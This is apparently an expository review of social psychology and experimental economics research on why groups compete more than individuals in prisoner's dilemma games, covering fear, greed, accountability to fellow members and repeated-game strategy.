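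The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. When both sides switch from defection to cooperation in the equal game, each loses 20 credits from its own switch and gains 40 from the other's, a net gain of 20. A side with more power over the other's earnings loses 20 and gains only 20, while a side with more power over its own earnings loses 40 and gains 40. In both cases the powerful side earns the same from mutual cooperation as from mutual defection, so for that side the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Powerful participants may have defected more because they had nothing to gain from mutual cooperation, whether or not power made them greedier.

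This may also help explain why the gap between groups and individuals looked smaller when power was unequal. Powerful individuals already defected so often that groups had little room to defect more. But this does not explain why the gap was only three points among participants with less power over the other's earnings, who would still have gained from mutual cooperation. The difference between the equal and unequal games was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so it may be due to chance.

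The results fit the fear explanation poorly, because expectations did not follow the pattern of defection. Averaged over all five positions, group members had worse expectations than individuals (3.56 against 3.31), though both averages were on the favourable side of "unsure". In the equal game, where the gap in defection was largest, group members' expectations were no worse than those of individuals. In the unequal games, group members expected worse of the other side but defected only slightly more than individuals.

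After choosing, group members rated distrust somewhat higher as a reason for their choice than individuals did, with averages of about 3.9 and 3.5. But people who have just defected may cite distrust to justify themselves, so the expectations they reported beforehand are better evidence. The design may also understate fear, because group members who never met could not alarm each other.

Concern with winning fits the choices better. It averaged about 4.7 among group members and 3.8 among individuals. It was also higher in the unequal games than in the equal one, and among powerful participants than among weak ones. Defection differed in the same direction in all three comparisons, and no other motive matched defection in all three.

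Wildschut and Insko then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference in defection between groups and individuals is associated with a difference in motive. Concern with winning accounted for about 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 16). The whole gap was 11 points, so this motive could in principle explain all of it.

However, the analysis rests on correlations. The researchers did not change how much anyone wanted to win, and they asked about it only after the choice. The wish to earn as much as possible was also higher in groups, and it correlated more strongly with defection than concern with winning did (0.51 against 0.43). A rough calculation from the published averages and correlations suggests that this wish would also account for about 11 points, and distrust for about 5. These figures overlap, so they cannot be added. They suggest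 that greed mattered more than fear in this experiment, but they do not show whether group members mainly wanted more credits or wanted to finish ahead.

Experiments that change the payoffs are better evidence on that point. The 1985 game of McCallum and colleagues, in which competing could only lower the opponent's earnings, suggests that groups want to win. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, found that concern with their relative standing led groups to compete even when the two sides' interests largely coincided. But groups competed less the more it would have reduced their own earnings, so most groups seem willing to give up only so much of their earnings to win.

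## Whether a group shields selfish choices or demands them

If greed drives much of the gap, something about membership must make ordinary students greedier. The group may shield a member who already wants the extra money, by offering support, anonymity or the excuse of acting for the others. Or a member who has no wish to exploit anyone may defect out of loyalty, because members expect one another to put the group first.

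Loyalty and selfishness are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choice. Suppose three members split their earnings equally, and one gains 20 credits by defecting. The defector keeps just under 7, and the other two get just over 13 between them. A defector who claims to have done it for the group is therefore mostly telling the truth. A member who cooperates instead gives up the other members' earnings as well as their own.

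### What each account predicts

Accountability should reduce defection if anonymity frees members to be selfish, and increase it if they defect out of loyalty. Who finds out also matters, because the other side is likely to resent a defection. Members who fear blame should therefore defect less when the other side will learn how they chose, but members who care only about loyalty have no reason to.

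The shielding account makes no single prediction about how people choose when fellow members will know their choice. Defection should fall if those members disapprove of selfishness, but rise if they approve, because their approval is a form of support. So if people defect more when their own side will know, anonymity is probably not the cause, but either loyalty or support could be.

The altruistic excuse works only if other group members share the proceeds, so it needs a different test. Böhm and colleagues found more defection among people divided into groups even when their earnings were separate. Groups can therefore become more competitive without the excuse, though it may still add to competition when it is available.

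### Support from fellow members

In the 1994 grant summary, Insko named support among members, along with distrust, as a partial explanation of the effect. Insko and colleagues had tested this idea in two experiments published in 1993 under the subtitle *Further Evidence for Mediation by Fear and Greed*. Trained role-players consistently urged either cooperation or defection, and the groups learned after each round what the other side had done. The researchers concluded that members tend to support each other in pursuing immediate self-interest when their opponent is vulnerable.

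However, the role-players' advice could have worked in more than one way. Members who already wanted to defect would have heard a call for defection as support, while those who wanted to cooperate would have felt it as pressure. To tell these effects apart, a researcher has to know what members wanted before they talked.

In *Group vs Individual Performance in Mixed-Motive Situations*, Morgan and Tindale (2002) tried to explain why groups do better than individuals in negotiations where both sides can gain by trading concessions, but worse in dilemmas. Members of three-person groups each chose alone, then discussed the game and reached a consensus. According to Wildschut and colleagues' summary, when all three members had made the same choice, the group almost always kept to it. When two preferred to defect and one to cooperate, the group defected in 91% of cases. But when two preferred to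 cooperate and one to defect, the group cooperated in only 48%. A lone member who preferred defection therefore prevailed about half the time, compared with about one time in eleven for a lone member who preferred cooperation.

This asymmetry can make groups more competitive than individuals even if no member starts out more selfish than a lone player. Let p be the probability that a member initially prefers to defect, and assume that members form their preferences independently. The probability that the group defects is then roughly

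p³ + 0.91 × 3p²(1 − p) + 0.52 × 3p(1 − p)²

If p is 0.30, a simple majority vote would lead to defection about 22% of the time, so the group would be less competitive than its average member. The formula instead gives a defection rate of 43%.

Even so, the asymmetry probably explains only a small part of the gap in the standard experiment. Individuals in Takemura and Yuki's twelve comparisons averaged 15%, and with p at 0.15 the formula gives only 22% for groups. To reach the groups' average of 51%, p would have to be about 0.37, so members would have to be more than twice as inclined to defect before discussion as lone players. The calculation is rough because it applies figures from one experiment to others with different procedures.

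Morgan and Tindale thought that members share an understanding of the task, and that arguments that fit it can persuade even a majority. Wildschut and colleagues believe that the loyalty norm is central to that understanding. The results count somewhat against the idea that people need support before they press for a selfish choice, because a lone advocate of defection began without an ally and still won half the time. But the two cooperators may have been tempted to defect all along and only needed someone else to suggest it. Or they may have found the argument convincing, since defecting earns more in a single round.

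### When the other side will know

In *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995) directly tested the effect of anonymity. Groups voted in a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third option besides cooperating and defecting. Members who expected the opposing group to learn how each of them had voted chose defection less often and cooperation more often than members who did not.

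A lone player's opponent always knows who made the choice, whereas a group's opponents normally see only the result of its vote. Group members defected less when Schopler and colleagues made each member's vote identifiable to opponents, so anonymity probably accounts for part of the usual gap between groups and individuals.

The change may also have come from members' hope that a visible vote for cooperation would win the other side's trust, rather than from fear of blame alone. Schopler and colleagues discuss several interpretations without settling on one. They also found more expressions of distrust and greed in discussions between groups than between individuals, and took this as further evidence for both motives.

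### When fellow members will know

A 2015 paper by Wildschut and colleagues describes a 2002 experiment by Wildschut, Insko and Gaertner. Participants sat in separate rooms and believed that they belonged to a group playing against another group next door. Each made an individual choice. Some expected to meet their own group afterwards to discuss their decisions, while others expected to leave separately. Those who expected the meeting defected more.

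That experiment included no individuals, so it left open whether answering to other people makes everyone more competitive. The 2015 experiment added individuals. Its 236 participants, all women, each made one choice after a video conversation with their opponent. As in 2002, some expected to discuss their decisions afterwards with the other two women on their own side of the laboratory. The rest expected to leave separately and keep their choices anonymous. No meeting took place, and everyone received the same £1 for the game.

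After choosing, each woman also reported which choice she thought the other two on her side had wanted her to make:

| | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected, choice private** | 17% | 26% |
| **Defected, own side would learn the choice** | 14% | 50% |
| **Thought own side wanted defection, choice private** | 22% | 50% |
| **Thought own side wanted defection, own side would learn the choice** | 14% | 55% |

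Accountability to their own side raised defection among group members by 24 percentage points (p = 0.011) and made no significant difference among individuals. Group members defected more often than individuals by 36 points when their own side would learn their choice, and by a statistically insignificant 9 points when it would not. The evidence that accountability widened the gap was fairly weak (p = 0.041).

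If these women had been hiding selfish choices from their teammates, accountability should have reduced defection. Simple greed does not explain the result well either, because group members expected to split their earnings equally. Each would have kept only a third of what she gained by defecting, while an individual would have kept all of it.

Accountability seems to have worked by strengthening the link between what the women thought others on their side wanted and what they chose themselves. It did not significantly change what they thought the others wanted. When their side would learn their choice, the estimated defection rate was 53 points higher among women who thought the others wanted defection than among those who thought they wanted cooperation. When choices were private, the difference was 19 points and not statistically significant. In a mediation analysis, the perceived wishes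 of their side accounted for about 18 points of the 36-point gap (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

Accountability strengthened the link between defection and members' beliefs about what the others on their side wanted, as it should if accountable members are seeking approval. It did not strengthen the link between defection and any other belief or motive the researchers measured. Group members cared more about winning than individuals did, and feared their opponents more, but these motives predicted defection about equally well whether or not the choice was private. The same was true of how many others on their side they expected to defect.

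This part of the evidence has a weakness, because the women answered these questions after choosing. A woman who had defected and expected to explain herself to her teammates had a reason to persuade herself that they had wanted it. This could have produced the stronger link even if teammates' wishes had not influenced anyone's choice. This doubt does not apply to the increase in defection itself, which the researchers produced by changing what the women expected to happen afterwards.

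The sample size is also unclear. The researchers analysed pairs of opponents, and 236 women would make 118 pairs, but the published statistics correspond to 137 pairs. This discrepancy could matter because the p-value is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but the similar result from 2002 makes the main finding more believable.

Wildschut and colleagues also consider whether a norm is needed to explain the finding, since it is prudent to give other members what they want when they can approve or punish. They reply that a norm can grow out of prudence, and borrow an example from the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley. A wife likes dancing and her husband prefers the cinema, so they agree to alternate. The arrangement begins as a sensible bargain, but in time each comes to feel that the other is entitled to a turn.

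Group members may have misjudged what their teammates wanted. When choices were private, members expected an average of 57% of their teammates to defect, but only 26% did. Half thought the others wanted them to defect. Some may have been right, since a woman who cooperated could still have welcomed her share of a teammate's gains. But if members generally overestimate how competitive their teammates are, accountability can push them towards a choice that few would make alone.

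### Leaders and guilt

A leader who decides for a group cannot conceal their choice in a group vote or wait for someone else to propose defection. *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, by Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007), reports two experiments that compared leaders with individuals. In the first, leaders who had to answer to their group were more competitive than individuals. Shared responsibility is an unlikely explanation because these leaders made the choice themselves. The researchers attributed the difference to pressure to benefit the group.

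Guilt-proneness, a lasting tendency to feel bad about harming others, was also a factor in the second experiment. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about everyday lapses, such as letting a co-worker take the blame for one's own mistake. Guilt-prone leaders who did not have to answer to their group were less competitive than those who did, and did not differ significantly from individuals. Pinter and colleagues concluded that the discontinuity effect disappears when a group's leader is both guilt-prone and unaccountable. But the lack of a significant difference does not prove that these leaders were as cooperative as individuals, and the finding does not extend to less guilt-prone leaders.

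The result also suggests that the altruistic excuse is not enough to relieve guilt. An unaccountable leader can still claim to have exploited the other side for the group's benefit. If that claim were enough, guilt-prone leaders should have defected more than individuals even when unaccountable.

Guilt does not always benefit the other side, however. According to Wildschut and Insko, guilt-prone people compete less than others when they deal with another individual, but more than others when they act for a group and have its welfare in mind. They may feel guiltier about letting down their own side than about harming the other. Wildschut and Insko also cite a similar finding by Howard and colleagues that people who see themselves as closely connected to others used power more generously in negotiations between individuals but more exploitatively in negotiations between groups. Choosing considerate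 people to represent a group may therefore do little to make it cooperative if they direct their consideration towards their own side.

### Negotiators who answer to constituents

Researchers had studied representatives under pressure from their own side well before these experiments. *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) reviews this work. In 1972, Benton found that negotiators who were accountable to their own side took longer to finish, rejected more offers and made fewer concessions than those who were not. In 1981, Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer found that accountability led to more threats and worse agreements, even when both sides could have gained by trading concessions.

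Negotiators in these studies seem to have assumed that their constituents wanted them to be tough. Gruder found in 1971 that representatives thought their constituents cared much more about winning than the representatives themselves did. Benton and Druckman told some representatives that their constituents wanted cooperation and others that they wanted competition. Representatives given no instructions bargained much like those told to compete. Because of such findings, some researchers advised negotiators to avoid their constituents' scrutiny.

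Nearly all of this research came from the United States, mostly with white, middle-class participants. Gelfand and Realo suspected that accountability pushes people towards whatever their own culture approves of, which may not be competition. They expected accountability to increase cooperation among negotiators who scored high on collectivism, a measure of how much people value their ties to others over their independence.

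In their first study, 102 white and Asian American students negotiated the price, colours, billing date and circulation of an advertisement. Each represented a partner who played the manager. Accountable negotiators had to justify the agreement in a one-page essay, and the manager would then decide how many of their earned lottery tickets they could keep. Unaccountable negotiators reached a confidential agreement and split the tickets equally with the manager.

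Among accountable negotiators, pairs who scored higher on collectivism were more willing to make concessions, reported more cooperation and earned more points, but all three relationships were reversed among unaccountable negotiators. Gelfand and Realo suggest that people who weren't accountable were freed from others' expectations, so collectivists became less cooperative and individualists more so. In a second study, 109 American and Estonian students imagined a similar negotiation, and accountability again led those high in collectivism to see it as more cooperative.

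The first study had only 51 pairs, and accountable negotiators had a financial reason to please the manager as well as a social one. Negotiators also always faced someone of their own sex and ethnic background, so they may not have seen the other person as an outsider. Gelfand and Realo wondered whether accountable collectivists would compete against someone from another group.

In *Culture and accountability in negotiation*, Liu, Friedman and Hong compared participants from China and the United States. The cultural difference that Gelfand and Realo had predicted appeared only when the other negotiator belonged to the participant's own group. Collectivist values may therefore do little to make accountable negotiators gentler with a rival group. Takemura and Yuki's comparison gives this some support, since Japanese groups facing strangers defected about as often as American groups.

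In *Toward a Culture-by-Context Perspective on Negotiation*, Gelfand, Brett and colleagues extended the argument to negotiating teams in the United States and Taiwan. They proposed that working in a team may strengthen whichever norms are already prominent in a culture. If so, the effect of being in a group would depend on what members believe their colleagues approve of, and groups would not make people more competitive everywhere.

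### Whose approval matters

The 1995 and 2015 experiments seem to contradict each other, since accountability reduced defection in one and increased it in the other. Both results make sense if people adjust their choices to please whoever will know about them, because the other side would prefer cooperation, while members often assume that their own side wants defection. The same explanation fits a finding by De Cremer, Snyder and Dewitte, reported by Wildschut and colleagues, that individuals in a social dilemma competed less when they expected to meet the people they were playing with.

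In the standard experiment, what both audiences see encourages defection. Three people have to reach a consensus in the same room, so each has to take a position in front of the others, while the other side learns only the group's decision. Many boards and cabinets, including those that may control powerful AI, work in a similar way.

Still, an audience cannot explain the whole effect. In Wildschut and Insko's 2025 experiment, group members never met, yet in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma they defected 26 points more often than individuals. In the 2015 experiment, the gap was only 9 points when choices were private. The 2025 participants believed that a majority vote would decide, which may have let each of them feel less responsible for the result. But the 2015 participants spoke with their opponents before choosing, and that alone could have made them more cooperative.

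The shielding and loyalty accounts can therefore both be partly right. Anonymity protects members from the other side's blame, while visibility within the group exposes them to pressure from fellow members. If so, groups should defect least when the other side learns how each member voted but fellow members do not, which is nearly the opposite of how most committees work.

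## The view that groups understand the payoffs better

Explanations based on fear, greed, cover and loyalty concern what group members want or worry about. A rival view is that group members want much the same things as lone players but are better at working out how to get them because they discuss the payoffs. If so, groups should defect more than individuals when defection brings the higher payoff, and cooperate more when cooperation does.

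Economists also have reasons to expect groups to understand the payoffs better. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) summarizes experiments on several kinds of game in which teams were more likely than individuals to use the best strategy and learned faster how to raise their earnings. In one part of the paper's own experiment, one member of each pair decided without input from the other, and these pairs played much like individuals. Any advantage of teams therefore seems to come from talking and deciding together rather than from having a partner.

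### Where clear thinking leads to defection

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other side does. Suppose a lone player defects only if they notice this, and a group of three defects if at least one member notices and tells the others. If each person independently notices with probability p, the group defects with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

Individuals in Takemura and Yuki's twelve comparisons defected in about 15% of rounds, so the formula predicts a rate of 39% for groups. The actual average was 51%. In the 1990 experiment, individuals defected in 5% of rounds, which gives a prediction of 14% for groups, but they defected in 51%. For the Japanese experiment, the formula predicts 59%, and the actual rate was 50%. Pooled insight could explain a good part of the typical gap, but not of the largest gaps.

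However, those experiments lasted ten rounds, and over several rounds defection is not so obviously the better choice. The payoffs in Cooper and Kagel's experiment help to show when it is:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A earns 105, B earns 105 | A earns 5, B earns 175 |
| **A defects** | A earns 175, B earns 5 | A earns 75, B earns 75 |

Suppose both sides know that the match will last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so each earns 70 points more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the ninth round, both know that they will defect in the tenth whatever happens now. Cooperating in the ninth therefore cannot lead to cooperation later, and defecting again earns 70 points more. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. Two sides that follow it earn 750 points each,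 when they could have earned 1,050 by cooperating throughout.

The argument also works if the players know only the maximum number of rounds, because they can start from the last round that could occur. According to Cooper and Kagel, psychologists have typically told participants that a match would end at some unknown point between a minimum and a maximum. In the standard experiment, however, participants heard only that there would be more than ten rounds.

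Backward induction also requires each side to be confident that the other will follow the argument back to the first round. Suppose A expects B to cooperate until A defects. A then earns 850 points by defecting from the start, 1,050 by always cooperating, and 1,120 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. If A expects B to defect in the tenth round too, A does better by defecting in the ninth, earning 1,090 points instead of 1,020. Each time this reasoning is repeated, the first defection moves one round earlier.

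A side that doubts its opponent will take all these steps has good reason to cooperate for most of the match. The teams in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (Kagel and McGee, 2016) reasoned much like this, cooperating early while fully expecting defection near the end. Better understanding therefore does not have to mean more defection, even in a match of known length.

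### Where clear thinking leads to cooperation

Backward induction has no starting point if every round may be followed by another. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, there was always a 90% chance of another round, so a match lasted ten rounds on average, but no round was certain to be the last.

Suppose each side cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". Let d be the chance of another round. The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is 1/(1 − d), so a side that keeps cooperating can expect 105/(1 − d) points. A side that defects now earns 175 in this round and 75 in each later one, for an expected total of 175 + 75d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when

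105/(1 − d) ≥ 175 + 75d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 105 ≥ 175 − 100d, so d must be at least (175 − 105)/(175 − 75) = 0.7. Defecting gains 70 points immediately and loses 30 points in every later round. When d is 0.7, the players can expect 2⅓ later rounds, so the expected loss is also 70 points. When d is 0.9, they can expect nine later rounds, and the expected loss is 270 points.

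This calculation assumes that the other side will start by cooperating. A player who is unsure of that has to weigh the chance of lasting cooperation against the risk of being exploited in the first round. With a 90% chance of another round, the expected totals are:

| | Other side uses grim trigger | Other side always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Use grim trigger** | 10 × 105 = 1,050 | 5 + 9 × 75 = 680 |
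| **Always defect** | 175 + 9 × 75 = 850 | 10 × 75 = 750 |

Starting with cooperation earns 200 points more if the other side uses grim trigger, and 70 points less if it always defects. Let p be the probability that the other side uses grim trigger. Cooperating first is better when 200p > 70(1 − p), that is, when p is above 70/270, or about 0.26. The threshold is much higher when the match is likely to be shorter. If the chance of another round falls to 0.8, p has to be above 0.58.

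Even at 0.9, however, whether a group should cooperate depends on what it expects the other side to do. As Cooper and Kagel point out, no strategy in such a game is best against every opponent, and always defecting is the best reply to a side that always defects. A group that understands the game perfectly should still defect if it thinks the other side has less than a 26% chance of cooperating. Understanding and distrust therefore partly overlap as explanations, because even a group that understands the payoffs needs some trust to cooperate.

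The same calculation counts against the claim that groups in the standard experiment simply understood the game better. With payoffs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and a 90% chance of another round, cooperating first is better when p is above one in nine. Participants expected more than ten rounds, so they had at least as much to gain from lasting cooperation as the calculation assumes. Yet groups defected in half the rounds. Unless they were extremely distrustful or expected their opponents to forgive repeated defections, they were probably not maximizing their long-run earnings.

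### Rabbie and Lodewijkx on reciprocity

Jaap Rabbie, Hein Lodewijkx and their colleagues developed a psychological version of this view. In *Is There a Discontinuity or a Reciprocity Effect in Cooperation and Competition*, Rabbie (1998) proposed that groups pursue the long-term goal of mutual cooperation more than individuals do, provided they can trust the other side to cooperate. He predicted that groups would compete more than individuals if the other side seemed exploitative. Rabbie cited experiments from 1982 in which participants played against a programmed opponent.

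Rabbie also suspected that Schopler and Insko's procedures encouraged individuals to reciprocate cooperation and groups to reciprocate competition. In *Competition between Individuals and Groups*, Lodewijkx, Wildschut and colleagues (1999) suggest that this could happen through broken promises to cooperate, which may have started the competition between groups and kept it going. In the standard experiment, a group's representative could agree with the other side to cooperate and then return to group members who preferred to defect. The other side would feel betrayed and retaliate.

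Retaliation probably made the gap larger in some sessions, but it cannot have been the only cause. In Takemura and Yuki's experiment, groups defected more than individuals in all ten rounds, including the first, before anyone had broken a promise.

In the 1999 experiment, individuals and groups played against a cooperative opponent. Groups competed more than individuals when the incentive to cooperate was low, but not when it was high. The researchers concluded that groups adapt more readily to their circumstances in pursuit of their goals, rather than always being more competitive. Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest that groups pay attention to the payoffs, since the gap between groups and individuals disappeared in a game of chicken where both sides did very badly if both defected.

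Neither result is strong evidence that groups understand the game better. Explanations based on fear and greed also predict a smaller gap when cooperation pays well, because the conflict is then milder. And a side that wants to earn as much as possible should exploit an opponent that will cooperate no matter what. Groups that stopped doing so when the incentive was high may have expected retaliation or been satisfied with the rewards of cooperation.

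In 2006, Lodewijkx and colleagues developed these ideas into a "cautious reciprocation model". They drew on Pruitt and Kimmel's theory that people cooperate when they want mutual cooperation and expect the other side to cooperate, and on Robert Axelrod's work on how cooperation can develop between self-interested players. In their model, group members are more rational than individuals and more focused on results. Group members care about long-term earnings and fear retaliation, so they adjust their choices more to the conditions of the game.

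Greed and fear therefore have nearly the opposite effect from the one in Insko's account. A group that wants high earnings over many rounds has reason to cooperate, and one that fears retaliation has reason not to exploit its opponent. In the example with a 90% chance of another round, such a group would give up 70 points now to avoid an expected loss of 270 later.

Lodewijkx and colleagues reviewed earlier studies from Utrecht and research by Insko, Schopler and their colleagues, looking for signs that groups change their behaviour when the players expect a longer future, the opponent reciprocates, the rewards change, or one side moves first instead of both choosing at once. They found support for their model.

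Wildschut and colleagues found a smaller gap against reciprocal opponents, which fits this model but also fits the explanations based on fear and greed. Rabbie's prediction is more distinctive, because he expected groups to cooperate more than individuals with an opponent they could trust. Reinders Folmer and colleagues found that team representatives did not cooperate more than individuals with a reciprocating computer program that made no errors. But the representatives decided alone, so the study did not test whether discussion helps.

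### Krueger's account of projection

In 2007 the psychologist Joachim Krueger proposed an explanation that requires neither discussion nor a difference in motives. It starts from "social projection", the tendency to expect others to resemble oneself. In their meta-analysis *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, Robbins and Krueger (2005) found that people project more strongly onto members of their own group than onto outsiders.

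Players who project treat their own choice as a clue to what the other side will do. Let r be the probability that the other side makes the same choice. With the payoffs 20, 40, 60 and 80, a player who cooperates expects 60r + 20(1 − r), and a player who defects expects 40r + 80(1 − r). Cooperating looks better when r is above 0.75. A lone player who sees the opponent as a fellow student might put r at 0.8, and would expect 52 credits from cooperating and 48 from defecting. A group member who sees the opponents as a different sort of people might put r at 0.6, and would expect 44 from cooperating and 56 from defecting.

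In general, r has to be above 1/(1 + K), where K is Rapoport's index of how mild the conflict is. Projection can therefore also explain why people cooperate less in a severe conflict. With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, K is about 0.18, so r has to be above about 0.85.

Many theorists consider this reasoning mistaken, because one side's choice cannot influence the other side's independent, simultaneous choice. But Krueger's account could still be correct as psychology if people do reason this way.

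Wildschut and Insko replied that Krueger had confused two questions. The first is whether groups compete with each other more than individuals do, and the second is whether conflict with a rival group makes members cooperate more among themselves. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef had studied the second question in 1994. They compared two equivalent dilemmas in which each member could make a sacrifice for their group, one against a rival group and one with no rival. Members cooperated with each other much more when there was a rival. Strong projection onto fellow members might explain that finding, but it does not explain why the two groups are in conflict.

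The 2005 experiments by Insko, Kirchner and colleagues allow a more direct test of projection. Sharing a social category with the opponents should strengthen projection and so make people cooperate more and defect less. It did increase cooperation, but it also made groups defect more. Projection doesn't explain this increase in defection, but greed does.

### The 2007 verdict and its limits

In a 2007 review of the rival explanations, Wildschut and Insko concluded that fear and greed generally fit the evidence better than improved understanding through discussion, though they thought a complete explanation was still lacking. Rabbie had reached the opposite conclusion in 1998. All three researchers favoured the theory they had helped to develop, so their conclusions matter less than the experiments behind them.

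Some of that evidence counts against better understanding as the explanation, however many matches people play. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, participants defected more when a majority vote bound only the opposing set of three. Their own side was no more of a group than before, so better reasoning on that side is an unlikely cause. In the 1985 game of McCallum and colleagues, competing earned the chooser nothing extra, so a better grasp of how to earn money would not have made groups more competitive.

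In the 2025 experiment by Wildschut and Insko, the experimenter corrected any mistakes about the payoffs beforehand, and group members who never spoke to each other still defected more often than individuals. The effect therefore does not require discussion, though discussion may still add to it.

Other evidence is much weaker if groups learn from experience. Groups in the standard experiment failed to settle into cooperation, but this shows only how they behaved in their first match. A group whose early defections provoked retaliation never met a new opponent, so it could not start afresh with what it had learned.

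The same problem affects an argument in the 2007 review. Wildschut and Insko expected groups to benefit less than individuals from talking with their opponents, because groups find promises less credible and are more likely to exploit a promise they do believe. The gap between groups and individuals is wider in experiments with free conversation, which supports this. But in the repeated matches in Kagel's *Cooperation through communication* (2018), teams and individuals who could talk freely with their opponents both cooperated in 95% to 100% of first rounds.

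Single-round experiments cannot test whether groups are better at seeing the long-term value of cooperation, because cooperation has no long-term value in a single round. In their 2025 paper, Wildschut and Insko acknowledge that over many rounds, both sides would need to move from competing to cooperating to do well. Cooper and Kagel predicted from the discontinuity effect that teams would begin by cooperating less than individuals, and from evidence that teams learn faster that their cooperation would rise more quickly from one match to the next. These predictions can both be true, but a single match can test only the first.

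## Whether the difference survives experience

Psychologists usually ran only one match per group, so a group that began badly had no chance to start again with a new opponent. Economists usually have participants play many matches, each against a new opponent. Kagel and McGee did this with matches of exactly ten rounds, and Cooper and Kagel later did it with matches that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Both experiments drew students from the same university and used the payoffs from the previous section: 105 points each for mutual cooperation, 75 each for mutual defection, and 175 and 5 when one side exploits the other. A team was two strangers who typed messages to each other and had to agree on a choice. Each member earned the team's full payoff, so the stakes per person were the same as for a lone player. Opponents could not communicate with each other.

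### Matches of ten rounds

Kagel and McGee compared 52 individuals with 51 teams. In the first round of the first match, 61.5% of individuals and 41.2% of teams cooperated, as the psychologists would expect. In the first round of the fifth match, 50.0% of individuals and 70.6% of teams cooperated. The order had reversed, partly because individuals had become less cooperative. By the seventh match, the two rates were nearly equal.

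The evidence that teams stay ahead is weaker than the evidence that they catch up. Cooper and Kagel returned to these data and found that, in the last match that both individuals and teams completed, both opponents cooperated in the first round in 13 of 25 pairs of teams (52.0%) and 10 of 26 pairs of individuals (38.5%). Different choices in a few pairs could have closed that gap. The evidence that mutual cooperation grew faster among teams was also fairly weak (p = 0.074).

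The teams' chat messages help explain why many of them began by defecting. Of the 24 teams that defected at the start of the first match, 22 did so mainly for safety. Of the 17 that cooperated, 12 hoped to bring about mutual cooperation and its higher payoff.

Teams became more cooperative even though they stood to gain less from it than individuals did. In the early matches, opening with cooperation raised an individual's expected earnings over the match by 92 points but a team's by only 22, presumably because so many other teams were defecting.

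The teams cooperated strategically. They cooperated less than individuals did in the last round, when the other side could no longer retaliate, and in later matches they began defecting earlier. Under backward induction, these earlier defections should eventually have eliminated cooperation from the first round on, but Kagel and McGee found that the process was slow. When teams moved their first defection earlier, they typically moved it by one round.

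The payoffs show why. Suppose the opponent will cooperate through round nine unless attacked, and defect in round ten:

| First round in which A defects | A's total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Tenth | 1,020 |
| Ninth | 1,090 |
| Eighth | 1,060 |
| Seventh | 1,030 |

Defecting one round before the opponent earns 70 points more than defecting at the same time, but each additional round earlier reduces that gain by 30. Teams also tended to defect at the same point as in the previous match. Cooperation in the early rounds could therefore last for a whole session, though it might not last for fifty matches.

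### Matches with no known end

Cooper and Kagel's experiment removed the known last round. It compared 104 individuals with 58 teams, and each team stayed together for the whole session. Individuals completed 12 or 13 matches, while teams completed between 6 and 12 because discussion takes time. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave matches in paired sessions the same random lengths and ignored any match that only the individuals had reached.

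The table shows how often both opponents cooperated in the first round, in this experiment and in the earlier one:

| | First match | Last match in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten rounds, individuals** | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| **Ten rounds, teams** | 12.0% | 52.0% |
| **90% chance of another round, individuals** | 19.2% | 36.5% |
| **90% chance of another round, teams** | 10.3% | 55.2% |

These percentages count only pairs in which both sides cooperated, so they are lower than the share of players who cooperated. If opponents who have just met choose independently, the rate of mutual cooperation is roughly the square of the share who cooperate. On that assumption, teams in the second experiment cooperated less than individuals at the start of the first match (about 32% against 44%) but more at the start of the last (about 74% against 60%).

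The initial deficit in the second experiment is weak evidence, since it rests on 3 of 29 pairs of teams and 10 of 52 pairs of individuals. The evidence for the later change is stronger. Mutual cooperation rose significantly among teams (p = 0.028) but not among individuals (p = 0.292). The difference between the two increases was only marginally significant (p = 0.075) when the researchers treated each session as one observation, with six sessions of each kind, but it was significant at the 5% level in regressions that also accounted for match length and the players' experience.

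Teams began at almost the same low level of cooperation in both experiments, while individuals began much higher in the one with a fixed length. The size of the initial gap therefore depended mainly on the individuals, as it did when Takemura and Yuki compared Japan with the United States. Theory would predict the opposite effect of a fixed length, since a known last round should make cooperation harder.

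### How teams came to cooperate

Research assistants read the chats and classified each team's plan at the start of every match. In the first match, 55% of teams planned to defect throughout. By the fifth to seventh matches, the share had fallen to 32%, and about half the teams planned some version of grim trigger, often intending to overlook two or three defections before retaliating. Teams tended to start with a rough idea, such as cooperating a few times to see what happened, and improvise from there; few worked out a complete strategy in advance.

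Distrust was the most common reason teams planned to defect throughout the first match, and the assistants found it in 42% of these cases. Another 20% of these teams thought only about immediate earnings, and 19% discussed how their choice would affect later rounds but defected anyway. These messages are better evidence of fear than a questionnaire completed after the choice, because the teams wrote them while still deciding.

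Cooper and Kagel accept the psychologists' fear-based account of the first match, but they think short-sightedness about later rounds also played an important part.

One side usually had to take a loss before both could escape mutual defection. Of the teams that switched to cooperation without waiting for their opponent, 53% were trying to lead by example, and 24% wanted to find out whether the other side was willing. One team complained that "this is all so hard without communication". A team that cooperates with a defector gives up 70 points in that round, but mutual cooperation then earns it 30 more points per round than mutual defection, so three rounds more than make up for the loss. A single attempt therefore risks little in a match that will probably last much longer. Cooper and Kagel caution that leading by example might be less popular in shorter matches.

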